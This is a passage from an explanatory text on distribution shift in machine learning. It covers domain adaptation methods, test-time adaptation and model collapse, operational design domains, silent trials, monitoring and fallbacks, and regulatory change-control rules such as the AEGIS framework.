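*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that methods using group or environment labels suit simple shortcuts that change strongly, as in Colored MNIST and Waterbirds. Most of DomainBed's shifts are subtler and involve many features at once. *MetaShift* (2022) varied how much the training photographs differed from the test photographs, and found that specialised methods typically overtook ordinary training as the difference grew. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites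 a finding that earlier image datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts, and *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) criticises tabular datasets for not separating changes in the inputs from changes in the correct answers.

The reply is a good reason to report results for each kind of shift, but those results help only developers who can predict which kind they will face. Group DRO's gains on Waterbirds and the toxic comments came after someone had identified the relevant groups. IRM gained nothing on Colored MNIST without test data to choose its settings, even though its developers designed that dataset to demonstrate the method. A developer who knows that the next hospital has a different scanner can imitate some of its effects through augmentation, and one who knows about a shortcut can label the groups it affects. For developers without such knowledge,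 the evidence favours careful ordinary training on varied data or, when a suitable pretrained model exists, fine-tuning that stays close to it.

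## Adapting a model to its new context

When developers know where a model will be used, they can collect data there and adjust the model, which is called domain adaptation. Some methods need labelled examples from the target domain. Others need only unlabelled examples, either collected in advance or taken from the inputs that arrive during use. Methods that use less information about the target domain rely on more assumptions about how it differs from the training data.

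### Starting with a small labelled sample

The simplest method is to label some examples from the new context and train the model further on them. This can correct any kind of shift, including concept shift, because the labels give the correct answers for the new context. A small sample may be enough to reset a threshold or recalibrate probabilities, while retraining a whole network usually takes more examples. The gain can be large, as it was for the wildlife images in the DomainBed comparison.

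A network trained only on a small sample may memorise it, so developers often keep the old examples as well. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter trained on many people's email, whose new user has marked a few messages as spam. They analyse training that minimises

α × (error on target examples) + (1 − α) × (error on source examples)

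Pooling 100 target examples with 9,900 source examples gives the target data a share α = 0.01 of the total weight, so it has little influence on training. Setting α to 0.5 gives each target example 99 times the weight of a source example. The best value depends on the number of examples from each domain and on how much the domains differ. When Ben-David and colleagues trained models to classify the opinions expressed in texts, intermediate values of α worked better than training on source data alone, on target data alone, or on all examples weighted equally.

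This is the baseline for the other methods. If labelling 100 images takes an afternoon, a method that avoids labelling has to work well to be worth using.

### Weighting the old examples

Importance weighting, which Shimodaira proposed in 2000, needs only unlabelled target data but assumes covariate shift. It multiplies the error on each source example by

w(x) = Pₜ(x) / Pₛ(x)

In the two-site example, the share of day images falls from 80% to 20%, so each gets a weight of 0.25. The share of night images rises from 20% to 80%, so each gets a weight of 4. An average over the weighted source examples then matches the target domain:

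0.80 × 0.25 × 95% + 0.20 × 4 × 60% = 67%

Developers can therefore use the weights to predict accuracy at the second site as well as to retrain the model for it.

The weighted average is less precise, because a few examples now dominate it. The number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision is

(Σw)² / Σw²

With 80 day images weighted 0.25 each and 20 night images weighted 4 each, the effective sample size is 100² / (80 × 0.25² + 20 × 4²), or about 31. If only one of the 100 images were a night image, its weight would be 80, and the effective sample size would be less than two.

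For inputs more complicated than "day" or "night", a domain classifier, trained to tell source images from target images, can estimate the weights. If it was trained on equal numbers of each and gives an image an 80% probability of coming from the target, that image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

Weighting cannot make up for inputs that the source data lack, such as images taken with a different infrared flash. It helps mainly when a model is too simple to fit all its inputs well. Such a model cannot fit both day and night images well, and the weights shift its fit towards the night images. A large network that already fits every training example gains little from weighting. Group DRO had the same problem after full training.

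### A limit on the target error

Ben-David and colleagues proved an upper limit on how badly a model can do in the target domain. Leaving out an allowance for the limited number of examples, it is

target error ≤ source error + ½ × distance between the domains + λ

Developers can measure the source error with labelled source data.

The distance depends on the class of models, for instance all networks of a certain design. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The distance is twice the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs of models in the class. Measuring it requires no labels.

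The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single model in the class achieves. If no model does well in both domains, λ is large, and training on the source is unlikely to produce a good target model.

If the source error is 5%, half the distance is 10% and λ is 3%, the target error is at most 18%. The actual error can be much lower, because a large change in the inputs does not always harm a model, as with the Philips pathology images.

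The limit is also hard to use because nobody can measure λ without target labels. In the earlier example of swapped "cat" and "dog" labels, the distance between the domains is zero, but any model's errors on the two domains add up to 100%, so λ is 1 and the limit guarantees nothing. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) adds that adaptation is impossible without further assumptions when the domains don't overlap. It compares the problem to causal inference, which also relies on assumptions about quantities nobody can observe.

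### Making the two domains look alike

The limit suggests a way to train a model. If its features contain no clue to which domain an input came from, the distance between the domains is small, and a low source error should carry over. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, built this idea into a network called DANN. It trains on labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples:

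1. A feature extractor turns inputs from both domains into features.
2. A label predictor learns to predict the labels of the source examples from their features.
3. A domain classifier learns to predict which domain each example came from.
4. The training program adjusts the feature extractor to lower the label predictor's error and raise the domain classifier's error.

The fourth step uses a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. This layer passes the features on unchanged but multiplies the returning gradient by a negative number, so training adjusts the feature extractor to hinder the domain classifier instead of helping it. After training, the model no longer needs the domain classifier.

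The domain classifier's error rate ε also gives an estimate of the distance, 2(1 − 2ε). The estimate is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance (ε = 50%) and reaches its maximum of 2 when the classifier is always right.

DANN reduces the first two terms of the bound, but nothing in its training keeps λ small. Because λ depends on the features DANN learns, making the domains look alike can increase it.

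### When matching features mixes up the classes

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where this fails completely. The source inputs are numbers from −1 to 0, and the target inputs are numbers from 1 to 2. The right answer is "yes" between −0.5 and 1.5 and "no" elsewhere, so one rule gives the right answer for every input in both domains.

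Now suppose a feature extractor adds 1 to the source numbers and subtracts 1 from the target numbers. Both domains then run from 0 to 1 and match perfectly. But the correct answer is now "yes" in the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. Whatever a model answers for a given number, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%.

Differences in class frequencies cause a milder version of this problem in ordinary data. In the earlier example, 20% of patients at a specialist clinic had a disease, compared with 2% at a general clinic. If the features have the same distribution at both clinics, the model must diagnose the disease equally often at both. If it diagnoses 20% of patients, at least 18% of the general clinic's patients get a false diagnosis. If it diagnoses 2%, it misses the disease in at least 18% of the specialist clinic's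 patients. At any rate in between, the two clinics' error rates still add up to at least 18 percentage points. These errors occur because the feature extractor can match the two distributions only by giving some healthy patients at the general clinic the same features as ill patients at the specialist clinic.

Zhao and colleagues proved a general lower limit for two classes:

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (D_labels − D_features)²

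Both D's are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The limit applies when the labels differ at least as much as the features do. For the two clinics with matching features, the limit is 3.4 points, much less than the 18 points from counting diagnoses. But the limit also applies when the features match only partly.

When DANN was trained on pairs of digit datasets that differ in how often each digit appears, target accuracy peaked within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source training accuracy kept rising. This fits the theory, although other causes could produce the same decline. A developer without target labels would see only the rising source accuracy and might keep training.

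*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods like DANN fundamentally flawed when class frequencies differ between domains. Zhao and colleagues suggest aligning the class frequencies too. Developers could first weight the source classes to match the target frequencies, but they would have to know those frequencies. The label-shift method for estimating them assumes that each class looks the same in both domains, which developers who need DANN usually have reason to doubt.

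### Training on the model's own answers

In self-training, a model labels inputs from the new context. Developers keep the high-confidence labels, called pseudo-labels, train the model on them, and repeat the process. This can work when most of those labels are correct. For instance, a model that already works well on dusk images might train on its own labels for them and then do better on slightly darker images.

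Self-training fails when the model is confidently wrong, as the cow and deer example shows. Suppose developers at the new site train the model only on its answers with a confidence above 90%. These answers come from the 38% of images where shape and background agree, for which the model's confidence is about 99%. Only 63% of these answers are right, because the background is usually misleading at the new site. Training on them also could not teach the model to rely on shape over background, since the two cues never conflict in the selected images.

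Many methods try to make pseudo-labels more reliable by using two copies of the model. The student trains on the pseudo-labels, while the teacher produces them. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's:

new teacher = β × old teacher + (1 − β) × student

where β is often 0.999. Averaging over many steps smooths out some of the student's errors. Methods may also average the teacher's answers over several altered copies of an image. CoTICA, which Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) present in *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts*, does this with 14 copies for pixels where the model is unsure, and sets the confidence threshold separately for each class in each image.

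### Adapting during use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model using the unlabelled inputs it receives, often without access to the training data. The normalisation layers' stored averages can be wrong for a new sensor, so the simplest version replaces them with the mean and spread of the current batch of images.

This assumes that each batch contains a similar mix of classes to the training data. Suppose a feature is 1 for diseased leaves and 0 for healthy ones, and half the training leaves were diseased. The mean and spread are both 0.5, so normalisation turns the two values into +1 and −1. In a batch with 90% diseased leaves, the mean is 0.9 and the spread is 0.3. Diseased leaves now get +0.33, much closer to the midpoint between the classes. In a batch with only diseased leaves, every value becomes 0, so the model can no longer use the feature to detect disease.

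Tent, a widely used method, also trains the model during use. It relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. With two classes, a 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90/10 prediction 0.33. For each batch, Tent does the following:

1. It re-estimates the normalisation averages.
2. It computes the entropy of the model's predictions.
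3. It changes the normalisation layers' scale and shift parameters, which stretch and move the normalised values, so as to reduce the entropy. The other weights stay fixed.
4. It keeps these changes for the next batch.

Lower entropy means more confidence, which helps only if the model becomes confident in the right answers. A model can reach an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value, by giving every image the same label with complete confidence.

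Continual variants are meant to keep working as conditions change. EATA skips images whose predictions are uncertain or very similar to earlier ones, and penalises large changes to the original weights. CoTTA uses a student model and a slowly changing teacher model, and resets 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step.

### Collapse and resetting

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, call a model collapsed if adaptation has made it less accurate than the same model without adaptation. They suspected that existing tests were too short to detect collapse, so they built one with 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual test. In the new test, artificial corruptions such as blur and noise change gradually from one kind to another. The table gives accuracy in percent on the usual test and on the new one at medium difficulty.

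| Method | Shorter test | Longer test |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Normalisation averages only | 31.5 | 27.9 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 1.4 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 7.7 |
| EATA without its penalty on weight changes | 43.8 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 35.4 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 38.9 |

EATA without its penalty did better than full EATA on the shorter test but collapsed almost completely on the longer one. Re-estimating the averages did not cause a collapse, probably because it starts over with each batch and so cannot accumulate errors.

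RDumb adapts much like EATA without its penalty, but resets the whole model to its original weights every 1,000 steps. This discards whatever the model has learned while adapting, including its mistakes. RDumb beat full EATA on both tests. With a vision transformer, a different kind of network, the scores on the longer test were 42.0% without adaptation, 38.5% with EATA and 50.2% with RDumb.

The best interval between resets may depend on the application. A camera that records 30 images a second takes about 36 minutes to supply 1,000 steps of 64 images each. A wildlife camera that takes 100 images a day would need 640 days, long enough for the seasons to change several times between resets.

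According to *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026), a slowly changing teacher only delays collapse. With β at 0.999, the original weights make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 steps but less than 1% after 5,000. The rest comes from the student, including errors it learned from earlier pseudo-labels. These errors make the teacher's new pseudo-labels worse, which adds further errors to the student.

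To fix this, they freeze the teacher at its original weights and use the student's predictions. They tested this method on five long streams of images, four of which repeat a shorter sequence 20 times. The table gives average accuracy in percent. AdaContrast is another method that uses a teacher.

| Method | Batches of 10 images | Batches of 64 images |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 36.4 | 36.4 |
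| Normalisation averages only | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Tent | 14.5 | 17.4 |
| CoTTA | 16.9 | 42.7 |
| CoTTA, frozen teacher | 42.1 | 45.1 |
| AdaContrast | 26.0 | 38.2 |
| AdaContrast, frozen teacher | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| RDumb | 46.2 | 53.3 |

Small batches make adaptation harder because their averages are noisier and the model takes more training steps for the same number of images. Across four methods, the original versions scored at least one point below the unadapted model in 21 of 40 tests, while the versions with a frozen teacher did so in three.

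Freezing the teacher can also prevent useful learning. On one stream, it lowered CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%. However, when Sójka and colleagues repeated that stream 100 times, CoTTA ended up much less accurate with a very slowly changing teacher (β = 0.9999) than with a frozen one.

Accuracy also fell when images arrived sorted by class, even with a frozen teacher. Such an order is realistic, since a camera watching a herd may record hundreds of images of the same species in a row.

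### Driving in bad weather

Lee and colleagues tested adaptation on the ACDC street scenes, using a model trained in clear weather. They ran the model through the fog, night, rain and snow scenes three times. The table shows mean IoU in the third round and the average over all three rounds.

| Method | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | Average, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 69.1 | 40.3 | 59.7 | 57.8 | 56.7 |
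| Tent | 67.5 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| CoTTA | 70.9 | 41.0 | 62.7 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| CoTICA | 75.4 | 44.4 | 67.3 | 65.3 | 62.9 |

CoTICA helped least at night, which fits the earlier evidence that many night images contain less information. A better starting model may help more than adaptation. The 2026 method described earlier, which trained only on clear-weather images, scored higher than CoTICA in fog, in snow and at night. The two studies used different networks, so this is not a controlled comparison.

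Tent hurt performance more in a longer test with artificially altered images and an older network. On brightened images, its score fell from 70.1 in the first round to 39.2 in the tenth. The unadapted model scored 60.4 throughout, and re-estimating only the normalisation averages gave a steady 69.1. Adaptation can also hurt when the model starts out weak. For a model trained on video-game images, CoTTA lowered the ACDC score from 37.7 to 35.8, though CoTICA raised it to 39.6.

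### Depth estimation and the UT3 method

Methods that use entropy or pseudo-labels depend on the model's answers being mostly right. Test-time training avoids this dependence by giving the model an extra task whose right answer is already in the data. In the depth-estimation study described earlier, Upadhyay used two such tasks. In one, the network fills in hidden parts of an image. In the other, it uses its estimates of depth and camera movement to reconstruct one video frame from another. Training on these tasks adjusts layers that the network also uses to estimate depth.

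Adapting the model during use cut the average relative error by about a fifth in each condition, to 0.251 at night, 0.233 in fog and 0.228 in rain. It did slightly better at night than the copies fine-tuned in advance for each condition, and worse in fog and rain. With both methods, some of the gain may come from adapting to simulated images.

Too much training can make adaptation less effective. At night, with the frame-reconstruction task alone, the error was lowest after about 16 training steps per frame and then rose. When the model adapted often, starting each round from the previously adapted weights also hurt performance, while returning to the original weights avoided this problem. The results for RDumb on a very different task show the same benefit from returning to the original weights.

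A car has little time for 16 training steps between frames. Upadhyay's method, UT3, therefore trains only on frames where the network's uncertainty about the hidden parts is unusually high compared with images from the source domain. It keeps the adapted weights until the next such frame. UT3 reached the best performance about 70% faster. It relies on conditions changing slowly between those frames and on the network's uncertainty rising when they do change.

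### Rice diseases in three datasets

In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, Paul (2026) tested whether re-estimating normalisation averages helps models classify rice leaf photographs from a new dataset. The study used three datasets totalling 5,419 images, one with white studio backgrounds and two photographed in the field. Three networks averaged a macro-F1 of 0.719 when tested within a dataset and 0.436 when tested on another.

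These figures understate the loss because the transfer tests included only the two or three classes that both datasets shared. Random guessing would score about 0.44 on average if those classes were equally common. The transferred models therefore did little better than guessing, if at all.

Paul then recalculated the averages on the whole target test set, so small batches cannot explain the results.

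| Network | Average change in macro-F1 | Transfers improved |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | −0.119 | 0 of 6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | −0.060 | 2 of 6 |
| MobileNetV2 | +0.013 | 3 of 6 |

Five of the 18 transfers improved, although the study's abstract describes the harm as uniform. The harm tended to be greater where class frequencies differed more (rank correlation 0.62), as expected from the example with diseased leaves. But the 18 results come from only three datasets, so the correlation is weaker evidence than its p-value of 0.009 suggests.

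Stronger augmentation during training raised the average transfer score by 0.070 and improved 15 of the 18 transfers, without needing any target data. For these datasets, it was a better choice than adapting the averages.

### Choosing a method without target labels

Every method here has settings, such as the learning rate, and a poor choice can make the method fail. When Sójka and colleagues made CoTTA's learning rate ten times larger, its accuracy on one data stream fell from 56.0% to 10.3%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. Researchers can use test labels to find good settings, but developers who adapt a model without labels can't.

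*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) compared ways to choose settings for adaptation methods without target labels. The ranking of the methods changed with the selection rule, and some methods that did well with settings chosen using test labels did badly when those labels weren't used. On harder shifts, label-free selection could pick settings that made the model useless. The main difficulty was that the selection rules often could barely distinguish good settings from bad ones.

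Choosing the settings with the lowest entropy would favour a collapsed model that gives every image the same label. Source accuracy is also a poor guide, since in the DANN experiments it kept rising while target accuracy fell. Weighting labelled source examples by importance gives a nearly unbiased estimate of target error, but only under covariate shift and where the domains overlap. Testing settings on a short stream can miss a collapse that comes later.

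With a small labelled target sample, developers can roughly estimate a model's accuracy. For 100 random images and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. A sample of that size is large enough to detect a collapse to 1%, but often too small to choose between methods a few points apart, such as EATA and RDumb. Developers could also train on those 100 images, but they would then need other labelled images to test the result.

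## Deployment limits, local tests and fallbacks

If neither training nor adaptation makes a model reliable in a new context, its operator can still limit where it is used and how much harm its errors do. Operators usually first write down the conditions the model is suited to, then test it on data from the new site, run it alongside existing practice without acting on its outputs, release it in stages, and monitor it. They also keep a person or a simpler system ready to take over.

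### Writing down the conditions

The operational design domain (ODD) is the written description of the conditions a system is meant to work in. For a self-driving car it might be "motorways, by day, in good weather". For a mammography system it might list the machines, their software versions and the ages of the women.

Writing an ODD catches only the mismatches that somebody can foresee. If NHS Grampian had checked its machines against an ODD for Mia, it would have learned that the developer had never evaluated the system on the Selenia Dimensions. But few buyers would have thought to include the software upgrade that later changed Mia's recall rate.

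Car makers usually build the ODD from driving scenarios. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from the data instead and sets out the parameters that define the ODD. This makes it easier for software to check each input against the ODD's limits.

Such checks can fail too. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a car can use satellite positioning to confirm that it is on a motorway, but may need computer vision to recognise fog, and computer vision makes mistakes. Because fog is rare, needless stops are likely. If 1% of driving time is foggy, a detector that recognises 99% of foggy minutes but reports fog in 2% of clear ones would be wrong in two thirds of the minutes it flags.

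Developers training the detector need examples of every way the car could leave its domain. The National Academies warn that nobody can check before deployment whether those examples cover the departures that will occur.

### A fault detector in a new power grid

*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) lists 24 root causes of AI risk, including an inadequate ODD, and works through a few of them for a power-grid system. The system looks for high-impedance ground faults, in which a line leaks current into the ground through a poor conductor such as dry soil. These faults can start wildfires, and even specialists find them hard to identify. A neural network uses the voltage and current over time to classify each case as a fault or not. If it detects a fault, it alerts a person, who decides what to do.

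Grids differ in size and climate, and temperature and humidity affect the readings, so a detector that works in one grid may not work as well in another. Under the plan, developers retrain the detector's network on data from the new grid before moving it there. Software then regularly compares recent readings with the training data, and a significant difference can lead to more retraining.

Schnitzer and colleagues developed this example in four hours of interviews with the project's lead data scientist and domain expert. They did not measure how much accuracy the detector would lose in a new grid or how much the plan would recover.

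The plan has weaknesses because faults are rare. A new grid may have few recorded faults to train or test on. Even if the detector found every fault in a local test of 30, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. Almost all readings come from normal operation, so the regular comparison could miss a change in what faults look like. The person overseeing the detector sees only its alerts, so they can't catch the faults it misses.

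The National Academies' newer guidance would address some of this. It recommends dividing the domain into scenarios and setting an accuracy target for each, so that good results in common conditions cannot hide bad ones in rare conditions. For the grid, the scenarios might include dry soil, wet soil and storms. A separate team would collect the test data, and staff would keep collecting unfamiliar cases and retraining the system on them.

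These steps require more data on rare faults, and a new grid lacks that data. The National Academies also conclude that current machine-learning components do not meet safety-critical standards, because their performance is not guaranteed to be consistent across all operating conditions.

### Local tests and silent trials

Testing a model on a site's own past data can show how the site's equipment, mix of cases and labelling practices affect performance, if the sample is large enough. But it can miss problems that arise only in live use. For example, a laboratory result may be recorded under the time the blood was drawn, although doctors received it hours later. A model tested on such records could use results that would not yet be available in practice.

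A silent trial, or shadow mode, catches this kind of problem by running the model on live data without showing staff its answers. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for software that coordinates clinical work, puts each update through regression tests, which check that existing functions still work, and then through shadow mode before giving it more autonomy. In the trial by Kelly and colleagues, about two weeks of silent running were enough to show that Google's mammography system recalled too many women.

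A silent trial can quickly reveal an excess of alarms, because counting them needs no diagnoses, but missed cancers take much longer to find. The trial also covers only the season in which it runs, and it cannot test responses to alarms because staff do not see them.

### Robotaxis in Denver

In a staged release, an operator starts with few users or close supervision and relaxes the limits step by step. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has done this in Denver. According to The Denver Gazette (2025), a Waymo manager told Boston officials in July 2025 that the company had not yet validated its system for driverless operation in snow. That September, Waymo (2025) announced it would bring cars to Denver in the autumn to prepare for a driverless service.

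Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes four steps in preparing for winter weather. The company studies the range of conditions, from light dustings to icy streets. It designs one system for all its cities, then tests it on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. Finally, it expands the service under guidelines that, like an operational design domain (ODD), determine when the cars may operate based on local conditions.

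Denver then had its hottest and driest winter in nearly a century, so the cars drove in little snow there, according to Westword. A spokesperson replied that what one car learns benefits the whole fleet. Waymo (2026) said in February that it was validating the system in some of the country's snowiest cities.

In July, Waymo (2026) announced that cars in Denver and three other cities would soon drive without a specialist on board, at first only for employees. Waymo has since opened the service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa.

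These stages limit who is exposed to the risk, but they don't ensure that the cars encounter the conditions that matter. A fleet can spend months in supervised driving during a mild winter and hardly ever drive in local snow. An operator could prevent this by requiring a set amount of driving in each condition before a stage ends. Experience from other snowy cities is a reasonable substitute if the cars and sensors are the same. It is probably a better substitute than one hospital's results are for another's when their scanners differ.

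The announcements are evidence of the order in which Waymo takes its steps. They are not evidence of how well its cars drive in winter, because they give no error rates for snow, and the July announcement does not mention snow.

Waymo also goes back a stage when it changes vehicles. According to the July announcement, its new Hyundai cars drive with a specialist on board while the company validates them. This is a sensible precaution, given how much accuracy some detectors lost when Embacher and colleagues moved the cameras from an SUV to a smaller car.

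### Monitoring and falling back

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes the later steps as a control loop. Monitoring measures how the system behaves, tests compare the measurements with a specification, and the possible responses include retraining, reverting to an earlier version and handing over to a person. The loop works only if somebody has decided in advance which measurement triggers which response. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) found that US defence policy lacks clear triggers for detecting drift, retraining a model and reauthorising it.

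The right response depends on the cause. Returning to an earlier version of a model can undo a bad update, but it would not have helped in Grampian, where the change was in the mammography machines rather than in Mia.

When a model is unsure about a single input, a cautious action may be enough. The National Academies give the example of a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. It should slow down and move closer until it gets a better view. When conditions fall outside the operational design domain (ODD), a person or a simpler system has to take over.

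That fallback needs enough capacity to handle every case, because a shift often affects them all at once. If a model reads 80% of a hospital's scans on its own and radiologists read the rest, switching it off multiplies the radiologists' work by five that same day. A snowstorm can likewise stop every robotaxi in a city within an hour.

People who take over from a model must also be able to do its job. The National Academies cite studies in which human monitoring broke down as tasks became more complex and each person supervised more robots. In the power grid, specialists struggle to recognise faults that produce small currents. Conventional protection equipment could take over instead, but it mainly catches large fault currents and tends to miss small ones.

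### What the law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the data used to develop a high-risk system to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties (National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

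Most of these duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the Act to a hypothetical diagnostic classifier trained on Indian and American data and sold in Germany. The German distributor would take on the provider's duties only if it sold the classifier under its own brand. The Act regulates systems placed on the market, so a provider can comply even if no one has tested the classifier at a particular hospital.

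In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a Predetermined Change Control Plan, which describes the intended changes to the model, the procedure for making and testing them, and their expected impact. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) summarises the FDA's final guidance of August 2025 on these plans.

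The EU has a similar rule. According to *Update Opacity* (2026), a substantial modification triggers renewed duties under the AI Act, but Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider specified in advance.

Both rules cover changes to the model, but many of the losses described in earlier sections came from changes in its surroundings. US incident reporting doesn't fill this gap. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 adverse-event reports on AI devices, which found that gradual performance loss cannot be reported because it is not an adverse event.

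### AEGIS

AEGIS turns such change plans into fixed decision rules. Its developers at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden released a preprint in March 2026, and a journal version followed on 13 October, according to Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*. The framework supports manufacturers and regulators, who still have to make the decisions.

Each time new data arrive, AEGIS tests the version in use on them. It also tests a retrained candidate on a fixed set of cases that never enters training. In the preprint's sepsis example, the rules for the candidate apply in this order:

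1. Reject it if its sensitivity is below 65%.
2. Send it for clinical review if it only just passes, or if its sensitivity is more than 1.5 points below that of the first approved version.
3. Approve it with closer monitoring if between 30% and 70% of 34 input features have shifted, or if measures such as fairness raise concerns.
4. Otherwise, approve it.

A separate alarm goes off if the model version in use does badly on the new data or if more than 90% of the features have shifted.

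The researchers ran eleven rounds on intensive-care records, using a fixed test set of 4,067 patients from one hospital. The first six rounds used ordinary data from that hospital, and all six versions were approved. The table shows the first round and the last five, most of which the researchers designed to trigger particular decisions.

| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Features shifted | Decision |
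|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initial training data | 72.3% | 93.3% | 0% | Approve |
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 80.9% | 88.1% | 41% | Approve with closer monitoring |
| 7 | First hospital | 70.2% | 95.0% | 0% | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 distorted records | 69.7% | 95.6% | 100% | Approve, alarm for version in use |
| 9 | First hospital | 82.4% | 85.6% | 3% | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 42.8% | 99.9% | 100% | Reject, alarm for version in use |

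The framework blocked the dangerous version in round 10, but the results also reveal problems with the rules:

- The candidate in round 8 should have gone to clinical review, because its sensitivity was 2.6 points below that of the first version. Afdideh and colleagues report it as approved.
- If 80% of the features had shifted, that shift would have triggered neither closer monitoring nor the alarm.
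- The version approved in round 9 gave false alarms for 14.4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 6.7% for the first version. The rules allow this because they compare only sensitivity with the first version.
- New data joined the training set whatever the decision, so the corrupted records would have remained there for the next version.

The 1.5-point limit is also very small for this test set. If 8.8% of the test patients had sepsis, as in the initial training data, there were about 360 cases, and the drop that triggered the review in round 7 amounts to seven or eight patients. Afdideh and colleagues recommend confidence intervals for small samples but consider 4,067 patients enough to do without them, even though sensitivity depends only on the patients with sepsis.

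A fixed test set can also favour the old context over the new one. In a second example, researchers added pre-surgery scans to the training data of a model that outlined brain tumours in post-treatment scans. On the fixed test set, which contained only post-treatment scans, the last approved version had a Dice coefficient of 0.742 (a measure of overlap from 0 to 1), and the next five versions scored between 0.698 and 0.723.

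AEGIS rejected all five because they performed worse than the approved version, although each scored above the minimum of 0.676. On incoming batches of pre-surgery scans, scores rose from 0.892 to 0.931. The batches differed, so some of the increase may be due to chance, but a hospital that mainly scans patients before surgery might have preferred a rejected version. The fixed test set should therefore match the ODD, and someone has to update it when the ODD changes.

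### Small sites and central approval

A small hospital could not run these checks reliably by itself. With 500 test patients and the same sepsis rate, it would have about 44 sepsis cases, and its estimate of sensitivity would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Afdideh and colleagues did not measure how much staff time, computing or storage their framework needs.

Central approval is better suited to questions that can only be answered with many rare cases, such as how often a model misses a disease. A regulator or a national screening programme can pool cases from many hospitals, so one good test serves them all. Either can also require manufacturers to disclose which machines the training images came from. The Swiss screening programme learned this only through its own study.

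But a central body cannot know when each clinic upgrades its software. In Grampian, the upgrade happened on a different date for each machine. Only local monitoring can catch such changes as they happen, and it can be as simple as counting how many women the model flags for recall.

It therefore makes sense to test accuracy on rare cases centrally, and to ask each site only to check its equipment against the operational design domain (ODD), run the model silently for a few weeks, count alarms and report changes. A site that cannot do this, or has nobody to take over when the model fails, is probably better off without the model.
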